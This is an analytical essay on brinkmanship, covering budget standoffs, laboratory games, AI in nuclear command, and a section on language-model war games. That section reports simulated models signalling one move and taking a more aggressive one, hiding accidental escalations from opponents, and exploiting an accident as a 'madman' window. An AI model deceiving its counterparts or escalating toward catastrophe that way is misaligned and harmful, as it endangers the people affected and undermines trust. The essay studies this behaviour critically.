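A country can survive a strike, a tariff war or probably even a short default. If W and L are both 1, each side's critical risk is 50% when C, the loss from disaster, is 3, compared with 18% when C is 10. Politicians may therefore accept risks in a budget dispute that they would not accept in a nuclear crisis. They can also credibly threaten a loss that is certain rather than merely possible, such as a tariff.

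Civilian disputes also repeat. There were 13 debt-limit standoffs between 2011 and 2025, and all ended without a default. As with nuclear crises, this record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each standoff had a 5% risk of default, there would be about a 51% chance of getting through all 13 without one. Repetition also raises L, because giving in once may invite further demands, and a higher L increases the risk a side will accept.

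Investors have also learned from repeated standoffs. Some lenders no longer accept Treasury bills that mature the next day as security for loans, and many firms have written plans for a default. GAO found less disruption to short-term lending in later standoffs than in 2011 and 2013. These precautions make a panic less likely, but they may also weaken the market signals that push politicians to settle.

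Outsiders can change the rules of a civilian dispute. GAO has urged Congress to replace the debt limit, and Popli (2026), in *How Democrats Could Work With Trump to Eliminate the Debt Ceiling*, reports that both Trump and Brendan Boyle, a leading House Democrat, want to abolish it. Voters can remove a government that holds out too long. Courts can cancel a threat, as they did when they ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. The administration has said it will use another law to replace those tariffs, so China has to judge both whether Trump would impose the new ones and whether they would survive in court.

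## Experiments with people and language models

In a strike or a tariff war, outsiders cannot see how much each side stands to gain or lose, so they cannot tell whether either side held out too long. Experimenters can set the payoffs and compare what players do with what the theory predicts. But they cannot expose anyone to a real disaster, since a student who loses is only a few euros worse off and a computer program loses nothing.

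### When people quit

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, reported what they believed was the first laboratory war of attrition. Their 282 participants played 24 rounds each at the University of Mannheim in Germany and earned up to about €20. In most sessions, two players paid for every second they stayed in, and the one who stayed longer won a prize worth 100. Each player knew their own cost per second but only the range of the other's. The table shows when players should quit if costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 2.2 and 4.4 per second.

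| Player's cost per second | Predicted quitting time | Total cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 65 seconds | 162 |
| 3.0 | 29 seconds | 86 |
| 3.5 | 14 seconds | 47 |
| 4.0 | 5 seconds | 19 |

A player with a cost of 2.5 should be willing to spend more than the prize is worth, just as a side in Sorokin and Winter's model may exceed its critical risk.

People gave up earlier than predicted. With a clock running on the screen, they stayed about 18% less time than predicted on average. Practice did not bring them closer to the prediction. Players who got a new partner every round quit just as early as those who met the same partner repeatedly, so collusion probably doesn't explain the early quitting.

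Dislike of risk is another possible reason, because it makes waiting less attractive. But it should have the same effect when players name their quitting time in advance, without a clock. In those sessions people fell only about 8% short, which could be chance. Watching the cost mount may make people give up sooner, although the difference between 18% and 8% is too small to be sure of this.

In other experiments, by contrast, people waited longer or spent more than theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp describe a 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players each waited for someone else to pay for something that would benefit them all. Everyone knew everyone's costs, so theory predicted that somebody would volunteer at once, but people waited much longer. Hörisch and Kirchkamp also list 15 results from contests in which everyone, including the winner, pays their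 full bid. In 11 of them, people spent more than predicted.

People therefore have no general tendency to hold out too long or give in too soon. Quitting early would make a nuclear crisis safer, but these games do not test brinkmanship because they carried no chance of disaster.

Crossing a road is closer to chicken. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a walker and a car repeatedly decide whether to yield as they approach each other. When people met a real driverless vehicle under controlled conditions, their yielding followed the S-shaped curve the model predicts. But they presumably did not expect the vehicle to hit them, and might behave differently if they did.

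### Language models playing chicken

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers can make one play a game by describing the rules in writing and asking for a move. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including chicken and a version with a heavier penalty for crashing. The instructions labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, so the models could not react to a word like "swerve". The same players met for ten rounds and could see the full history.

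Most models nearly always yielded. Affonso measured risk-taking by the share of rounds in which a model chose the dangerous move, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. That may not be too cautious, since each player defies only 10% of the time in the mixed equilibrium with W = L = 1 and C = 10. But with those payoffs, a player does better to defy if its opponent yields more than 90% of the time, so an opponent that recognised such a cautious model could win nearly every round.

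Affonso suggests that the caution may come from training that penalises extreme outputs. The models differed much more in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. How a model plays one kind of game is therefore a poor guide to how it will play another.

Chicken is also one of five games that *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses to compare models. Results from different studies are comparable only if the payoffs are similar, which they sometimes aren't. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) gave models personality types and had them play several games, including one called chicken. In that version, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 10 and the second gets 1. Both get 0 if they make the same choice, so a crash is no worse than both swerving. In the mixed equilibrium each player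 goes straight 91% of the time, so a model that went straight that often would not be reckless.

### A tournament of simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models into war games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the framing of the scenario.

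Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a longer contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 but a much larger army.

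On each turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing the other's current choice:

1. They assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and their own judgement.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced an intended move, called a signal, and then chose an actual move, which could be different.

The menu had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number that showed how aggressive it was, but the models received only descriptions in words. The opponent received each signal on the following turn, along with the action the model had actually taken.

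Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more aggressive, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. The model learned that this had happened, but its opponent saw only the result. This brings the tournament unusually close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because a model that chose "final nuclear warning", one step below full nuclear war, ran a 5% to 15% risk of starting the war.

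### How often the models threatened and used nuclear weapons

At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both did in 95% of games. Payne reports tactical nuclear use (limited strikes on military targets) in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
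|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use are probably a little too high because they count every option from limited nuclear use upwards, including threats against cities. Payne notes that such threats were made three times without anyone having used a nuclear weapon.

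Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side was told that the other was about to strike first. The other two were accidents that followed extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one, though a model that was losing might reduce the violence. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

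Opponents seldom backed off after nuclear threats. They de-escalated after 25% of actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. For tactical nuclear use and above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28 cases) in another. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives the 25% figure for tactical use alone, which makes such use look more effective than it was. These figures don't measure how much difference the threats made, because they don't include how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat.

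Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other as highly credible and finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game of each kind is not enough to support a general conclusion.

The size of the nuclear arsenal did not decide the games either. The side with over five times as many warheads won ten of the 18 games that were not between copies of the same model. That side also had a smaller army, so this is not a clean test of nuclear superiority.

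### How deadlines reversed the results

In nine games the scenario set no deadline, although play stopped after 40 turns. The other 12 games ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the end won. The table again leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
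| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents learned they could escalate safely. Claude Sonnet 4's actions mostly matched its announcements at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases.

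GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of games without one. On the last turn of one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and wrote that the alternative to using a nuclear weapon was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

This fits the theory fairly well. A player that is behind can wait and hope to recover as long as there is another turn, but on the last turn it has to accept the whole loss or gamble. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, although the other half ended well before it.

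The evidence that deadlines caused these reversals is thin. If deadlines made no difference, a reversal at least as sharp as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true for Claude Sonnet 4's. The two reversals are also not independent, since three of GPT-5.2's six wins with a deadline were against Claude Sonnet 4.

Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios. One involved an expected nuclear attack and another a plot to overthrow the government, so the higher stakes may have mattered as much as the time limit. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

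### How the models read accidents

There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. After each one, the simulation prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent, but no model said that its escalation had been unintended. Some instead tried to exploit the accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

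The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 described it as having a consistent bias towards escalation. Payne compares this to the familiar human error of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. It also resembles Jervis's finding that leaders overestimate how well their opponents control events.

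However, assuming the worst may often have been reasonable, because actions went well beyond the announced move in 10% to 24% of turns, depending on the model, while accidents affected only about 7% of choices. A model that admitted to an accident would also have been hard to believe, since one that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing. Still, the models did not try to explain the accidents, even though a false alarm is most dangerous when neither side can explain it.

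In one game, GPT-5.2 did less than it threatened for most of a 20-turn crisis. On turn 19, Gemini 3 Flash predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated the strikes into full nuclear war.

### Did the rules reward winning over survival?

The game's rules largely encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game at once. A concession could only lose ground, and the two sides had no way to agree on a settlement. Threats against cities also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which added to the incentive to use one.

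Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn, so one side could attack the other's cities and win. This made defiance much too safe for a game of chicken. Full nuclear war came up three times in about 650 choices, so the average chance that an opponent would reach it on a given turn was under 1%, far below the critical risk of 18% in the earlier examples.

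The written scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, the winner would take everything, and a third included the line "all options must be considered". We should expect any player trying to win this game to refuse to concede, so the models' refusal is weak evidence about what a model would do if losing territory were better than nuclear war.

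But the rules cannot explain all of the results. A model that played only for territory would have chosen full nuclear war far more often than these did. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly threatened it but never chose it, and GPT-5.2 stopped short of it even when losing at a deadline. Something in the models' training apparently kept them from choosing full nuclear war, though not from taking the earlier steps towards it. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

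### What simulated crises can show about real ones

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating contests between language models as war games. They argue that war games are meant to study how people with different experience and beliefs make decisions under pressure, whereas a game between language models provides information about the models. Payne largely agrees and describes the work as a study of machine psychology, but also hopes to use models to explore human crises once researchers know where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

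Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. The models learned from the writings of Schelling, Kahn and other strategists, who mostly analysed threats and resolve. There is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that opponents will believe their threats, and the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training material.

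This explanation is plausible, and Panda and Reddie present it as uncertain. It cannot be complete, because models from different companies presumably learned from much the same books yet behaved very differently. Affonso's models presumably learned from those books too, yet most yielded when the game was abstract and had neutral labels.

Another possible influence is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Payne suggests that this training may have made GPT-5.2 restrained by default, but that a deadline could override the restraint. Payne admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as suggesting nearly the opposite, that this training makes models more willing to escalate.

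The setting may also have encouraged the models to act out the Cold War. For instance, the leader of the weaker nuclear power was described as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the three models behaved differently in the same setting and that each played both sides. This shows that the setting did not determine the results on its own, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive.

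Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models. Affonso's results varied widely between versions, with cooperation falling from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rising from 8% to 57% in Google's. Payne has published the code, so other researchers can repeat the tournament with current models. They could also change the scoring so that a nuclear war counts as a loss for both sides.

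## Automated agents and machine speed: more tempting, more dangerous?

A government that threatens nuclear war has to convince its target that somebody would give the order. If a computer could launch the weapons by itself, nobody would have to give the order, which might tempt governments to automate their threats. Machines that act within seconds might also make crises more dangerous, but this is a separate question, because how dangerous a threat is doesn't determine how useful it is.

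### Handing the threat to a computer

Pauly and McDermott accepted Powell's point that a nuclear war requires a human decision, except when a doomsday machine already exists. Schwartz and Horowitz examine that exception in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), arguing that a computer won't check whether a launch would be suicidal unless someone programs it to. A leader who switches on an automatic launch system therefore gives up more control than one who makes a public threat or puts forces on alert. But the leader still has to build the system, activate it and leave it running.

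In the territory example, such a machine would remove the defender's option of accepting the loss. If it worked perfectly, it would commit the defender without leaving anything to chance, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

A system based on machine learning could reintroduce chance. Its owner may be unable to predict how it will react to a situation it has never encountered, and could then say truthfully, as Schelling's theory requires, that nobody controlled the outcome. But the owner would not know the odds either, and could not adjust them. This argument is theoretical, and no government is known to have tried using a system this way.

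### A survey of British politicians and voters

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO attack. The table shows the difference automation made.

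| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

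The second survey left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, which made the two versions more alike. The politicians read both versions in random order.

Automation had a modest effect. In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the ordinary one, but 42% to 47% supported crossing it in either case. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 54% supported attacking after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use, compared with 45% after an explicit nuclear threat. Making the nuclear threat explicit therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as automating it.

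The politicians thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions, yet were less willing to risk it when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. In the notation used earlier, if backing down is easier to justify, L is lower, and so is the critical risk, even if the danger is the same. The difference could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect on the answers to any of the three questions, there would still be about a 6% chance of a difference this strong on at least one.

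**Automation may also make yielding less attractive.** In the first survey, it raised the perceived danger of defying Putin by about 12 points and the perceived danger of an accident without any defiance by about 13. If the two answers are comparable, giving in reduced the perceived danger by no more than it did without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents might encourage a target to back down, but it should do so only if backing down leads the other side to switch the machine off.

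The survey also skipped the hardest step, proving that the system was on, by telling people that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not want to show an enemy the program's code, and it would have good reason to claim to have such a system without taking the risk of building one. They reply that a target may back down even if it only thinks the claim could be true. As with the discarded steering wheel, whether the target backs down depends on how likely it thinks the claim is to be true.

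### What the Soviet Union built

Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand, is the nearest real thing to a doomsday machine. Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. It is a backup in case an attack destroys the normal chain of command. Special rockets would take off and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Ryabikhin adds that its exact capabilities are unknown and that nobody has confirmed reports that it uses AI.

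People who should have known disagree about whether it could launch without a human decision:

- General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in a 1992 interview that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, so that nobody had to push a button. But he also said it was switched off except in a crisis. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, published the record.
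- General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other officials contradicted him.
- The journalist Nicholas Thompson described a partly automatic system in an interview published by KPBS (2009). Once an official had switched it on, it would look for signs of a nuclear explosion and check whether it could still reach the Defence Ministry. If it could not, it would pass the authority to launch to a junior officer in a bunker.
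- The Russian nuclear expert Pavel Podvig, whom the blog post Sovietologist's *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009) quotes, wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic version.

Schwartz and Horowitz also describe the system as having an officer in the bunker. That is probably the safest account to rely on, though the evidence does not rule out a fully automatic mode.

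Moscow did not use Perimeter to threaten anyone at the time. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it came into service, did not know about it. Thompson argued that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real. Perimeter could serve that purpose in secret, unlike the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it.

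Korobushin's figures show why the leaders might have felt rushed. Radar could confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first missile landed. If they then took ten minutes to decide, less than four minutes remained. But Korobushin emphasised being able to launch quickly, so Thompson's explanation is plausible but not certain. If it is right, the best-known automated nuclear system was meant to make a hasty launch less likely.

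Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev publicly alluded to Dead Hand in the summer of 2025, while President Trump was demanding a ceasefire in Ukraine. According to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025), Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move. Shelton's *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (2025) reports that the Kremlin then played the matter down. Trump did not back off, but an online insult from an official with little influence is a poor test of what a deliberate automated threat would do.

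### A machine good enough not to need chance

Better technology could also make brinkmanship less tempting. A government that could prove its machine would punish a particular act would not need to create a shared risk of disaster. If the target understood the proof and could comply, it would hold back and nobody would run any risk.

A perfectly reliable machine would also remove the accidents and misunderstandings that brinkmanship relies on. The target would know that nothing could happen unless it crossed the line, so it could take everything up to that line. A government would therefore have to draw the line carefully and anticipate every way around it.

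This argument holds only if the proof is possible, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier about inspecting programs. Threatening certain punishment is also worthwhile only if the threat rarely fails. A government could program a lottery into the machine instead, but it would then have to prove the odds.

Automation is therefore most tempting to a government that believes it can convince its opponent and has little to lose. Schwartz and Horowitz mention a country losing a conventional war, or one that fears a first strike against its leaders. Most leaders would dislike giving up control over such a decision. Even people who want more AI in nuclear command often do not support automatic launch. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, a speaker who favoured using AI across almost the whole command system made an exception for releasing weapons without human supervision. But the strategists Adam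 Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States develop its own automated response system.

### Ten minutes to respond

In the war of attrition, a higher hazard did not make disaster more likely overall as long as both sides could quit immediately. But if a target needs ten minutes to understand the situation, decide and stop its forces, disaster can happen during those ten minutes, and a higher hazard makes that more likely.

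Ten minutes is realistic for a very urgent decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the Russian system as designed to get permission for a nuclear launch within that time. Korobushin said that once leaders had decided, the order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. The table assumes that an order to stop would travel just as fast. If the hazard *h* is constant, the chance of disaster during a delay of length *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*).

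| Hazard | Chance of disaster in ten minutes | Chance of disaster in 13 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per hour | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 1% per minute | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% per second | 99.8% | 12% |

The earlier war of attrition had a 10% chance of disaster. Quitting ten minutes late leaves that chance at about 10% if the hazard is 1% per hour, but raises it to about 19% at 1% per minute and 99.8% at 1% per second.

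A threat that creates a hazard of 1% per second would be useless for the same reason as a black box that leaves the Russians no time to withdraw. A sensible government wouldn't create such a danger on purpose, but it might do so by accident, for example by connecting systems that react to each other faster than anyone expected.

These hazards are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Many decisions are much slower than the ones in the table. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that leaders may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other situations. An automated system does not have to shorten a decision just because it can act quickly.

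### Programs that react to one another

Financial markets provide the best evidence of what can go wrong when fast programs interact. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings on this "flash crash" that September.

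They found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster as prices fell.

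This could happen without any program malfunctioning, since each followed a rule that made some sense on its own. Armed forces might face a similar problem if one side's automated patrols moved closer whenever the other side's did. The analogy is limited, however, because market prices could recover and the exchange had the power to stop everyone from trading.

Automation could also make it more likely that two governments commit themselves at the same time. Suppose each will switch on an irrevocable threat at a random moment within the same hour, unless it first learns that the other has done so. If the news takes ten minutes to arrive, there is about a 31% chance that both will commit. If it takes one minute, the chance is about 3%. But if automation shortens the hour to ten minutes while the news still takes ten, both will always commit. The danger depends on how fast governments can commit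 compared with how fast they can find out what the other has done.

Similar systems may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each side's system has a 10% chance of misreading an incident as an attack.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides misread the incident | 1% | 10% |
| At least one side misreads it | 19% | 10% |

Identical systems make war ten times as likely if it starts only when both sides misread the same incident, but less likely if one side's mistake is enough. The usual worry about shared errors therefore applies only to some kinds of escalation. It applies most clearly within a single country, where a second warning system is a poor check on the first if it repeats the same errors.

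Human checks have worked at least once. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the Soviet warning satellites later removed a channel that let operators assess the evidence by eye. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional.

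An operator may also trust the machine too much. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that supported their fears, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare over a NATO exercise in November 1983. Humans remained in charge throughout, but the program's results looked like independent evidence when they largely reflected the officials' own suspicions.

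Opponents can also attack the machine. The same paper reports war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who knew of a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. The exact figures may not carry over to real crises, but the results give a government a reason to hide its automated system, even though it has to reveal the system to use it as a threat.

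### When speed could help

Fast systems can also pass messages quickly. In the example of two governments committing at random, cutting the time the news takes to arrive from ten minutes to one made it about nine times less likely that both would commit. A program could also cancel a dangerous order in far less than ten minutes if its owner had authorised this in advance.

AI tools might help a government work out what a dispute is worth to it, which made disaster less likely in Sorokin and Winter's model. But they could do harm if they merely made leaders more confident of winning.

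Shorter wars leave less time for accidents. In the earlier example from Schram's model, evenly matched sides had about a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange. If automation made the war end four times as fast without changing the nuclear hazard per year, the chance would fall to just over 1%. If automation also made each day four times as dangerous, the chance would stay at about 5%. Machine speed therefore does not always make crises more dangerous, but nobody has good evidence on which of these outcomes is more likely.

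### Keeping the decision human

The most popular remedy is to keep humans in charge of nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that the US defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. France and Britain have also made some kind of public commitment, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

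The US–China understanding seems to have survived the change of American president, but it is still informal. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026: *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

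Schwartz and Horowitz would prefer a legally binding agreement among more of the nuclear powers, with each country also writing it into its own law. They accept that inspectors probably couldn't verify compliance, since an automatic launch program is easy to hide. But a formal promise would make announcing such a system more embarrassing, and an automated threat works only if its owner announces it. The agreement could therefore discourage automated threats better than it discourages secret systems like Perimeter.

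Governments may have an opportunity to make such a deal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

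Human control is not enough by itself, because leaders can still practice Schelling's kind of brinkmanship by creating danger with alerts and close encounters. It also does little good if the person in charge has two minutes to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it.

### Delays, hotlines and ways to stop

The flash crash shows that even a short delay can help. When futures prices fell too fast, the exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. More buyers came forward and futures prices began to recover, though many individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

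No exchange can impose a pause on two governments, so each would have to build a delay into its own forces and trust the other to do the same. A government that thinks an enemy could destroy its missiles on the ground will be reluctant to wait. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that cutting each side's high-alert force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the danger, because Russian forces would be about as vulnerable to a first strike as before. Delays are therefore easier to accept when a country's forces can survive an attack. They should apply only to escalation, since a delay in backing down increases the danger.

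Hotlines could help to explain accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the earlier models, hotlines may not make crises safer if governments respond by taking more risks. That objection is weaker when the danger moves faster than governments can react, because stopping sooner then reduces the risk directly. But a hotline helps only if someone uses it, and in Payne's simulated crises no language model disclosed an accident to its opponent. A call between officials would also be too slow if the danger lasted only seconds.

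The last remedy is to design threats that stop as soon as the target complies. This is fairly easy for a threat meant to prevent an attack, because the machine has nothing to react to unless an attack occurs. It is harder when the target has to withdraw. If the risk of disaster is 1% per minute and the threatener takes 30 minutes to confirm that a withdrawal has begun, the target faces a 26% chance of disaster after giving in.

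The machine could instead pause when the target announces that it will withdraw, and resume if the target does not. The target might use the pause to gain time, so the threatener would lose some pressure, but complying would make the target safer.
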